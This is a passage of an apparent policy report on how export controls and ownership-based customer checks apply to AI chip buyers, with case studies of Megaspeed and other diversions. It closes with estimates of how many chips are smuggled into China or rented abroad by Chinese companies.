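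He may not have given up any control. If the other 51% of A belongs to small investors who never vote, he still chooses the directors. A shareholders' agreement could also give him the right to appoint three of the five directors, whatever his stake. Davis Polk explains that under the rule as lawyers have long understood it, such control alone would not have made the company blocked. But OFAC warned that it might later add such a company to its list, and that dealing with the company could mean dealing indirectly with the person behind it.

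An owner with a larger stake has to sell more of it to get under an ownership threshold, but can choose the buyer. Torres Trade Law gives the example of a sanctioned person who owns 60% of a company and "sells" 20% to a relative or a shell company. On paper the person now owns 40%, but the same people may still run the company.

### The Affiliates Rule and whether it applies

Until September 2025, export controls were even easier to get around this way than financial sanctions. BIS applied Entity List restrictions to a listed company's branches but not to its legally distinct subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a new subsidiary abroad. BIS had to find and list each subsidiary, and the owner could then set up another.

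The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, introduced a 50% ownership test like OFAC's. In one of the bureau's examples, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third, which is restricted because their stakes total 50%. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the fourth is restricted too. When the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply.

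Exporters must find out who owns their customers, and BIS can penalize them even if they did not know that a customer had a listed owner. BIS also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for an exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer but can't determine how much. Before shipping, the exporter must determine the share, get a license or find an exception that applies.

As of late November 2026, the Affiliates Rule does not apply. It took effect on 29 September 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November. In return, China suspended its export controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match the extended US-China trade truce. According to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the Affiliates Rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. OFAC's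 50 percent rule still applies.

Lawyers seem to disagree about whether the Red Flag 29 duty continues while BIS's Affiliates Rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that it does, while the National Law Review treats it as something to prepare for by January. The second reading looks more natural because Red Flag 29 was part of the suspended rule. However, exporters still have to resolve the older warning signs, and an unclear owner may well be one of them.

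The suspension matters less for advanced chips than for most other goods, because the chip rules already restrict any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, such as a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. But the Affiliates Rule would not fill the gaps in this headquarters test. It covers only companies with listed owners, and most Chinese AI developers could avoid it because neither they nor their shareholders are listed. A listed company could also reduce its stake in a cloud provider headquartered in Singapore to 49% and keep the right to appoint most of the directors. According to the National Law Review, this kind of control would not automatically bring the provider under the Affiliates Rule.

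BIS expected some of these arrangements, and it describes large minority stakes and shared directors as a red flag that calls for more investigation. It can still add a company with such ties to the Entity List by name. It also asked for comments on whether the 50% ownership threshold was too high. A lower threshold would make the owner sell more shares to stay below it, but a company can separate votes from shares as easily at 25% as at 50%.

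Red Flag 29 applies only when the exporter knows that a listed company has some stake in the customer. A customer that has hidden all its owners behind nominees may therefore not trigger it, even though a customer that admits to one listed shareholder and can't account for the rest of its shares will have to answer more questions. Exporters still have some reason to investigate the customer with hidden owners, because BIS can penalize them even if they didn't know who the owners were.

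### When OFAC looks behind the shares

OFAC has become less willing to accept ownership percentages as final. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how blocked persons give up property "on paper only" while keeping their interest in it. One oligarch transferred his private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. A company that OFAC had listed for drug trafficking continued the same business under a new name with new nominal owners.

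The guidance lists seven warning signs:

- a sale on terms that unrelated parties would not have agreed to
- a transfer to a relative or close associate
- a transfer with no clear business purpose, or to somebody with no experience of the business
- a needlessly complex structure in places that make ownership hard to trace
- the blocked person's continued involvement
- a transfer shortly before or after OFAC listed the person
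- evasive answers about that person's role

None of these is decisive, and OFAC asks companies to consider all the circumstances together. It has already imposed penalties on this basis. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes three cases from 2025 that involved blocked Russian oligarchs. In one, GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, managed an investment for Suleiman Kerimov through his nephew. A lawyer had advised that the investing company was not blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC called the advice wrong and fined GVA Capital almost $216 million.

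IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, had similar legal advice about money from Kerimov, and written statements that the investing company was not acting for anyone under sanctions, but it paid $11.5 million to settle the case. In the third case, a former US official who had managed a trust connected to an oligarch paid $1.1 million, despite also having legal advice that the trust did not appear to be blocked.

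Of these cases, IPI's position is the closest to that of a chip supplier that relies on a data center's letter. A signed statement did not protect the firm, because its executives knew where the money came from. GVA's managers had dealt with Kerimov in person, IPI's had dealt with his representatives, and the trust's manager knew the oligarch's network. OFAC found that they had good reason to know the truth and had accepted paperwork that contradicted it. So the cases are not evidence that a functional test would help a distributor that has never met the buyer behind a new company.

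The guidance does suggest questions such a distributor could ask, including whether a developer moved its head office shortly after the November 2026 rule appeared, whether the new owners have ever worked in AI, what they paid for their shares, and who still decides which models to train. The invented developer could answer the question about its headquarters truthfully and still have trouble answering these.

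### Making an empty answer expensive

People will meet a test on paper when doing so is less of a burden than meeting it in substance or going without what they want. In Malta the minimum rent was €80,000 over five years, while living there for a year would have disrupted a wealthy applicant's business and family life. For compute, even having to staff a foreign head office might not deter smugglers. An office with ten employees might cost $2 million a year, and at the prices reported in October 2026, a smuggler could have made more than that on a single B300 system.

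A test of one countable fact, such as a lease, a registration or a 49% stake, is the easiest to meet on paper because the buyer knows exactly what to supply. Testing more facts makes this harder, especially if the evidence comes from different sources. A tax return, a payroll and the directors' travel records all have to agree, and one person can't forge them all. But the number of facts matters less than whether each is hard to buy. The Maltese applicants could pay the same adviser to arrange a flat, a club membership and a donation, but the adviser could not spend a year in Malta for them.

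A test of purpose catches arrangements that pass every other test, as in treaty shopping. It is weak because companies usually have several reasons for what they do. A developer might move to Singapore to get chips, but also to attract investors, to win customers who distrust Chinese software, or because its founders want to live there. The authority can refuse nearly every company that moves if access to compute only has to be one of the main purposes, but a good lawyer can always find another purpose if it has to be the only one.

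The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the test. Guinea lost partly because it had to prove that no link existed, and most of the evidence was in other countries. The abandoned EU proposal would have made a company without premises or staff prove that it was not a shell. A company knows who runs it, so it can usually produce the evidence much more easily than an official or a chip supplier can. An honest company loses some time and privacy by doing this, but a front has to invent a management it does not have.

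A presumption also has to be difficult to rebut. A letter from the data center may be enough to avoid the presumption in the November 2026 rule. Under Red Flag 29, an exporter that applies for a license because it could not determine the listed owner's share must at least explain to BIS in writing what it did to find out and why it failed.

A check made only at the time of sale can miss later changes. Liechtenstein waived its residence requirement for Nottebohm, who left as soon as he had his papers. A company can likewise have the right owners on the day of the sale and different ones a month later. Rechecking makes a front company more expensive to maintain, since its owner has to keep paying for the office and staff. Rechecks work best unannounced, because directors who know the date can fly in for the day. The National Law Review also recommends contract clauses that require customers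 to report a change of control and allow the exporter to hold or cancel shipments. These clauses help only with goods that haven't been delivered, so rechecks are more useful to a cloud provider, which can still cut the customer off.

### The case for a bright line

All these improvements make a test less predictable, which is a good reason to prefer a simple one. With a 50% threshold, a company can look up the shareholders, add the percentages and act on the answer. Two companies with the same facts will usually reach the same result, and a small exporter can apply the test without hiring a law firm. According to Davis Polk, OFAC deliberately chose the 50 percent rule, accepting narrower sanctions in exchange for a rule that businesses could follow.

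Davis Polk also objects that OFAC's warning signs describe a lot of ordinary conduct. Rich people put property into trusts for their children, and companies have complex structures for tax and legal reasons. Selling soon after OFAC lists a partner is one of the seven signs, but an honest owner will do the same to comply with sanctions. OFAC gives no worked example of how a company can clear up such a suspicion. The firms it penalized in 2025 had relied on lawyers who had read its published guidance, so others understandably don't know what to rely on now.

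When the test is vague and the penalties are large, many sellers will refuse anyone who resembles the target. A Singaporean company may lose its suppliers because of its founders' names, even if they emigrated from China fifteen years ago, and it will struggle to appeal because no rule defines what it did wrong. The International Law Commission worried about a similar problem for people who live outside their country of citizenship. A vague test also lets officials favor a friendly company or punish an unfriendly government, and their decisions are hard to prove wrong.

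Even simple tests add work for exporters. BIS concedes that checking ownership takes longer than searching a list of names, particularly when the shareholders are private, and its public screening list would no longer include every restricted company. BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to produce only about 205 more license applications a year. That could mean that few sales are affected, or that exporters would rather drop a customer than apply.

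The strongest argument against relying on a bright-line test alone is that evaders know exactly how much they must change to pass it. This matters little when evasion would gain the buyer a few thousand dollars, because restructuring a company costs more than that. But a developer that wants thousands of advanced chips can easily afford to restructure.

Order size therefore seems a sensible way to choose between the two. For small orders, a simple test of headquarters and ownership would spare honest buyers most of the cost and uncertainty. For the few very large ones, the authority could use the simple test only to identify the obvious cases, then require the buyer to show who manages it, where its staff work and who will control the finished model. The authority could reduce the risk of arbitrary refusals by publishing its decisions with reasons and letting buyers ask for a ruling before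 they sign a contract.

OFAC's guidance usefully limits the vague test by telling companies to look for the warning signs when they have information that a blocked person once had a documented interest in the property. A similar limit for chips would direct the harder questions at companies that used to have a Chinese headquarters or parent. It would spare most buyers but miss a front company set up from scratch.

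## Compute buyers that passed the checks: case reports

Suppliers have sold chips to companies whose owners, financing or customers later came under suspicion. The largest publicly known buyer of this kind is probably Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that acquired more than $4 billion of Nvidia equipment before the US government blacklisted it in November 2026. US authorities suspect that it helped Chinese companies get chips they could not lawfully buy. Megaspeed denies breaking any law, and by late November neither the United States nor Singapore had announced charges against it.

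News reports often don't distinguish between the accusations that Megaspeed shipped chips to China, that it rented computing power to Chinese companies, and that it hid who owned it. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company could hide its owners but keep all its chips in Malaysia, or rent openly to a Chinese customer with its ownership disclosed.

### A gaming subsidiary changes hands

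Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, it took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang, became Megaspeed's director and managing director. She left the board that November. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, became the sole director, and Swiftdata, a holding company about a month old that Tan also directed, became the sole owner.

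At the end of 2023, the company register showed Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent and a Singaporean director, so it would have passed a simple headquarters test. A supplier could also have seen that it had changed owners twice in a year and had hardly any business. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), which carries Reuters' reading of the filings, gives its 2023 revenue as zero and its loss as $21,283. This was a good reason to ask who was behind Swiftdata before selling Megaspeed anything expensive. None of it was improper, since people often buy and rename dormant companies.

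In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit that an interior design firm says it has occupied for more than four years, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. The firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed, although his firm and Swiftdata had the same company secretary. Nvidia could not have caught this by visiting before it sold, because Swiftdata moved there ten months after Nvidia had stopped supplying the group. When the newspaper visited Megaspeed's own office in October 2025, a neighboring tenant said the office had been empty for as long as the tenant had been there. A cloud company doesn't need many people in Singapore if its servers are in Malaysia, but somebody has to run a business of this size, and a supplier could have asked where they worked.

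### Who paid for the hardware

Megaspeed's total assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from almost nothing to $294.3 million. Its liabilities also rose, from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion, so it had acquired nearly all its assets with money it owed. Its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investments in 2024.

Megaspeed's auditors gave its accounts unqualified opinions, the most favorable kind. A supplier could learn little about Megaspeed's customers from these opinions, because an auditor checks whether the accounts fairly describe a company's finances, not who uses its servers. The supplier would have learned more by asking who was financing the purchases. Funding from an unclear source was one of the warning signs in Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme.

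The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) describes an agreement of 18 June 2024 that appears in Malaysian corporate records. Under the agreement, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. If Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, Apex would have a claim on the equipment.

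In May 2026, Culper Research, an American short seller, alleged that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, which is a reason for caution. The records confirm the financial link Culper described, but not the amount.

### Between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion

Published totals for Megaspeed's purchases differ because they cover different companies and periods. The table compares figures from The Straits Times, Hindustan Times (2026) and a report by C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks.

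| Source | Buyer | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, cited by The Straits Times | Megaspeed, through its affiliates | 2023 to November 2025 | At least $4.6 billion |
| C4ADS, citing press reports | Megaspeed | 2022 to 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| The New York Times, cited by Hindustan Times | A sister company in Malaysia | June 2024 to February 2026 | At least $4.8 billion |

The periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. C4ADS also seems to repeat the Bloomberg figure rather than confirm it independently. The New York Times used import records from the trade data company ImportGenius and counted equipment "containing Nvidia chips and technology", which may include more than the chips. Such records can show that servers arrived in Malaysia, but not whether they stayed there or who used them.

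Whichever figure is right, Megaspeed was too large a customer to overlook. In an October letter summarizing a New York Times investigation, Senator Cotton's office (2025) put its purchases at nearly 2% of the supplier's worldwide data center sales in the previous year.

### What the inspectors could see

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Mint. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. In May, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS officials and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive.

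The order of events suggests that the government's request, more than Nvidia's own checks, ended the sales. By then Megaspeed had been buying on a large scale for about a year.

In December 2025, Megaspeed listed on-site inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over the previous six months and claimed that they had found no evidence of illegal transfers. After the June inspection, however, the Justice Department took over the lead in a criminal investigation, so BIS apparently did not consider the matter closed.

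An inspection can be good evidence of where chips are. With the supplier's list of serial numbers, an inspector doesn't even have to count them all. Suppose 5% of a customer's servers have gone to China and the inspector picks 50 at random from the list. The chance that at least one of those 50 is missing is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

If only 1% of the servers have gone, the chance falls to 39%. The inspector must also choose which servers to check, because finding every server in racks the customer chose proves nothing about the rest. Even if a server is where it should be, a developer in Shenzhen may still be using it.

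Senator Cotton's office also wrote in its letter that US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. This looks odd, because a company that rents out chips has a strong reason to plug them in. A plan to ship the chips onward would explain the boxes, but they were still in Malaysia, and a construction delay would explain them equally well.

### How Nvidia could refuse a customer and defend it

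Nvidia publicly defended Megaspeed in October 2025, four months after putting the company on its "no sell" list. Nvidia's chief executive defended it again on 29 October 2026, calling Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual". He added that Nvidia had checked that the company was not illegally sending AI processors to China.

Nvidia could have been sincere in both its refusal and its defense. A supplier may refuse to sell to a company that is under investigation without concluding that the company broke the law. Nvidia's defense was about past conduct, mainly shipping. Its staff could have found the chips in their racks and still thought the customer too risky to supply again. Nvidia also had its own reasons not to admit that billions of dollars of its products might have been diverted.

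However, the US government apparently disclosed the listing only on 16 November 2026. Until then, a distributor that relied on Nvidia's public statements defending Megaspeed would have thought it was a customer in good standing, though Nvidia may have warned its distributors privately.

The purchases recorded up to February 2026 are harder to explain. According to the letter from Cotton's office, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia after authorities in Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down in the summer of 2025. Yet the trade database Sayari shows an Nvidia circuit board for a group of processors reaching Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, and The New York Times' total covers another three months. Megaspeed may have ordered some of this equipment before June, and some may have come from server makers or resellers, which Nvidia does not directly control. Trade records can also count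 a transfer between two companies in the same group as an import, even if nothing was sold.

The published total has no monthly breakdown, so we can't tell how much equipment arrived after Nvidia's refusal. If it was a lot, and it was new, other sellers kept supplying a customer that Nvidia had turned away.

### Seven names on the blacklist

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by the US export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS can list a company because of such a risk without proving that anybody diverted a chip.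 It did not name the products or the people it thought might receive them.

The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's. In the meantime, any seller that checked the Entity List for Megaspeed would have found nothing. The delay was partly a policy choice. A CNN report on Scripps News from shortly before the listing says the Treasury Secretary confronted the Commerce Secretary over his decision not to restrict Megaspeed.

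The seven names may not cover the whole group. BIS listed "PT Megaspeed International" as a Malaysian company, but "PT" is a prefix for Indonesian companies, and Malaysia's trade ministry said the company was not Malaysian. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list a Megaspeed International Sdn Bhd in Malaysia, a PT Megaspeed International Indonesia, and subsidiaries in Australia and the United States. A seller that checks only for exact name matches could clear all four. BIS's Affiliates Rule would have covered subsidiaries automatically, but it is suspended until January 2027. The gap probably matters little for advanced chips, because suppliers now need a license to export them to Malaysia or Indonesia and will recognize the Megaspeed name.

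MSFusion, another of the seven, bought land for a data center in the Malaysian state of Johor. It denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed, and corporate records show that a Cayman Islands holding company owns it, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list MSFusion as a subsidiary, so its ownership may have changed since. But Tan is still a director of both companies, and MSFusion has the same company secretary and registered address as Speedmatrix. If MSFusion's denial is accurate, it would have passed a 50% ownership test, though comparing directors and addresses would have given an exporter reason to ask more questions.

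Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed had announced on 12 November that an American law firm would count its chips and verify its compliance with export controls. If the lawyers check the chips' serial numbers against the records of Megaspeed's suppliers, they could largely settle whether the chips are still there, but the count would not show who has been using them.

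### Shipping, renting and ownership

The claim that Megaspeed shipped chips to China is the most serious of the accusations and has the weakest public support. U.S. investigators suspect it, and Malaysia is investigating Speedmatrix for possible diversion. Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix is allowed to bring servers into the country's data centers but not to export them. The empty offices, boxed chips and sudden growth are consistent with diversion, but also with a hastily built cloud business that has one very large customer. Investigators may have better evidence than they have published.

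There is much better evidence that Megaspeed rented computing power to a Chinese company. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba was one of its major customers in South-East Asia. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* (2026) recounts a Reuters report, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in the region. By Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate, that would pay for about twelve of the very large training runs they wanted providers to report. Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, compares the arrangement to renting a Ferrari when you aren't allowed to buy one.

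Apex's own filings list Alibaba as its ultimate parent, so even a brief KYC check by Megaspeed would have established who the customer was. Even then, the rental would have gone ahead, because most lawyers and companies thought such rentals were lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the limits it introduced in November 2026 as "new restrictions".

Under its disputed reading of its 2023 rule, BIS could still argue that the original sales to Megaspeed were unlawful if Alibaba's money paid for particular servers or if Alibaba used more than half of a data center's compute. But the reported payments don't show how much of any one data center Alibaba used.

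Singapore's authorities have established part of the concealment. Company records listed Tan as the sole director from November 2023, but Singapore's home ministry says Huang Le was Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and a key controller when its inquiry began in February 2025. US officials interviewed her as chief executive that June, 19 months after she left the board. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025. The police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offense over the server declarations. They did give her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, for providing inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. Six other people and Megaspeed itself remain under investigation.

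The register did not show who was running Megaspeed. It is less clear who owned it. C4ADS writes that its ultimate beneficial owners "may" have ties to China. Even if Megaspeed had openly declared Chinese ownership, that might not have stopped the sales, because the export rules depend on where a company has its headquarters, not on its owner's nationality. According to the letter from Cotton's office, most of Megaspeed's executives were based in China, and Tan lived in Shanghai. If so, a test of where the managers worked might have placed the company in China, although its registered address was in Singapore.

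### Servers with the wrong end user

In a separate case, Singapore police arrested several people in early 2025 and accused them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. The servers came from the American manufacturers Dell and Super Micro and went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister did not know at the time whether Malaysia was the final destination. Gao and Hawkins (2025) reported in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that the investigation began with an anonymous tip. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged four people in what appears to be the same case.

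Since Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, the charge is fraud, which treats the supplier as the victim. Prosecutors can win without proving that any servers reached China, but they must prove that somebody deceived the supplier. That may be difficult if the supplier's staff suspected the truth.

The manufacturers also sought evidence beyond declarations. The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in South-East Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought. Such an audit takes place too late to stop the original sale, but it can prevent further sales to a customer that no longer has its servers.

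US prosecutors have brought a larger case over about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. On orders of that size, the cost of an inspection can't excuse a failure to check. In Taiwan, prosecutors have charged nine people over an alleged scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong. A court may still reject these charges.

### Four chips for a blacklisted university

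Some buyers are so well known that nobody should need to trace their owners. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of China's leading universities with military ties, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought four Nvidia H200 chips for $250,000, according to procurement records that were later deleted from its website.

A seller that checked the list would have quickly found the university. The last company in the chain was probably a Chinese reseller that did not intend to follow American rules. Any check by Nvidia or a distributor would have been on an earlier buyer with a different name.

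The chips may have entered China lawfully. In 2026 the US government approved several Chinese buyers for the H200, and one of them could have resold a few. If so, the chips weren't smuggled, and the weak point was the licensed buyer's control over them. The procurement record gives the product and the price but doesn't show whether this happened.

C4ADS found similar purchases by searching Chinese government records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry, though such ties don't by themselves mean an institution is on the Entity List. The chips were usually a small part of a larger contract, and the sellers were companies without the usual credentials.

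Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a leading AI model, but a laboratory can still do useful military research with them. The purchases therefore matter if the rule is meant to keep chips away from particular institutions. They also suggest that KYC checks do little to stop small sales once resellers inside China have chips in stock.

### Sales and shipments that stopped

Nvidia's "no sell" listing is the clearest case here of a supplier cutting off a large buyer. It didn't prevent the previous year's purchases, and later trade records leave some doubt about whether the cutoff was complete. But if Megaspeed did stop ordering from Nvidia in mid-2025, the listing ended direct sales to the largest buyer in South-East Asia without a court having to find wrongdoing.

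Nvidia's reported decision to drop more than half of its Asian buyers must have stopped many other sales. Outsiders can't judge whether it dropped the right ones, because they don't know which companies failed the checks or how many were fronts. Companies that were wrongly refused have little reason to say so publicly, and front companies have even less.

Malaysian authorities have also reported that customs officers intercepted at least five illicit shipments of advanced chips in 2026. AFP's reporters saw a waybill on one container that listed the code for Shenzhen's airport as the destination. The reports don't connect these shipments to Megaspeed, but they do show that somebody had acquired restricted chips and was trying to move them to China, so one or more earlier checks had failed or never taken place.

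Refusing a buyer does not always prevent the supply. Cadence, for example, stopped supplying a blacklisted university's alias but supplied a related company instead. An investigator can tell whether a refusal worked only by following the buyer afterwards, which suppliers rarely have a reason to do.

### The buyers nobody hears about

Case reports are a poor guide to how often KYC checks work, because a buyer usually appears in one only after a check has failed and someone has noticed. The invented figures below describe 100 buyers who are hiding something, first under strong checks and then under weak ones.

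| | Strong checks | Weak checks |
|---|---|---|
| Give up before contacting a seller | 70 | 5 |
| Ask, and the seller refuses | 20 | 5 |
| Get the compute | 10 | 90 |
| Of those, exposed by investigators or reporters | 5 | 5 |

Newspapers would report five scandals either way, even though nine times as many buyers get the compute under the weak checks. A rise in the number of cases is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that more buyers are getting through or that BIS has hired more investigators.

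The buyers who get caught are also unlikely to be typical. Megaspeed attracted attention because it grew almost ninetyfold in a year and reporters can read company records in Singapore and Malaysia. The university published its own purchase, and an informant started the Singapore fraud case. A buyer that rents 700 chips through an established company with real offices, and pays from its own account, would leave investigators much less evidence. The known cases therefore probably make concealment look clumsier than it usually is.

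Buyers who were deterred leave even less evidence. A Chinese developer that expected a refusal and trained a smaller model or bought Chinese chips instead will not appear in any indictment. Neither will an honest startup in Kuala Lumpur that gave up because it couldn't produce the documents Nvidia wanted.

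## How much compute reaches restricted users: trade records, prices and estimates

Nobody counts the chips that end up with restricted users, so researchers rely on customs records, dealers' offers and cases that became public. They can document a few hundred chips, and their estimates from the remaining evidence go as high as 1.6 million.

### Fifty shipments

C4ADS searched Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records for its September 2026 report, *Covert Compute*. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At $25,000 a chip, the total would buy about 540 H100s.

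C4ADS could count only the shipments whose paperwork named the chips, so its total is a minimum. It would have missed any shipment declared as "computer parts", and some Chinese dealers have told reporters that they label their shipments as tea or toys. A few of the 50 may be errors, such as a wrongly declared chip, but these are very unlikely to outweigh what the records miss. The US case over Super Micro servers alone concerns almost 190 times as much money as the shipments C4ADS counted.

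All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used the same kind of data and found six shipments worth $642,060. Purchasing records have similar limits. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) includes a tender that a university had not yet awarded, so some of the 56 chips it attributes to universities may never have arrived. These records are useful for finding routes and company names, but they can't show how much compute reaches restricted users in total.

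### Estimates of smuggled chips

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China (CNAS, 2023). CNAS has since published much higher estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), as have ChinaTalk in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

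| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

An H100-equivalent measures a chip by its speed on eight-bit numbers compared with an H100, so one B200 counts as about 2.5.

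CNAS modeled two routes by which chips reach China. Shell companies buy small quantities from resellers, and real cloud companies acting as fronts buy larger quantities directly and send some on to China. CNAS took the number of fronts and the size of their orders from news reports where it could and guessed the rest. As a check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. But two brokers can advertise the same server, and CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

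Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. One starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say somebody diverted:

smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted. The Megaspeed figure rests on a Bloomberg report that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or on their way to another data center. Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having reached China.

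The share of smuggling that is detected matters even more, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, partly because researchers have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled is 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and fewer than 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible, although one of its footnotes gives 60% as the upper limit.

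The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. Reporters had found up to 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips but had spoken to only some of the owners.

The medians of the two calculations are fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000. Their closeness gives only limited support to either figure, because Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS, and both calculations use some of the same news reports. ChinaTalk also started from CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI then averaged its two results, which raised the lower end of the range to 290,000, above the lower end of either calculation. That would be justified if the errors in the two results were unrelated, but they are probably related. A single indictment can also change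 these estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, when the Super Micro case became public.

If the Super Micro indictment is accurate, at least tens of thousands of H100-equivalents reached China. A total in the hundreds of thousands seems likely, but any more precise estimate is mostly a guess about how much investigators missed.

All the diversion cases Epoch AI knows of went through middlemen, so suppliers were usually selling to a buyer with an acceptable name. Inspection doesn't always help either. A broker who calls himself William arranged an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, which was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff, who reportedly wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI lists all 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

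### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026, so even a perfect KYC check would not have stopped them.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents of compute abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips and over a third of all the compute it thinks China has. It estimated a range for each cluster that Chinese companies reportedly use abroad, added these up, and then multiplied the result to account for unreported clusters. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have in Johor, Malaysia.

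In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need and also got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. The two writers didn't compare numbers until they had finished. The companion article's author says that estimate relies on more guesswork and warns that both could be wrong by the same amount.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 minus the chips that are not for rent, such as those reserved for leading American developers, so it is not an estimate of what Chinese companies use. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000, if the press reports behind that figure are accurate.

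In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips provide about 45 times the compute that now triggers the license requirement for a single data center. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

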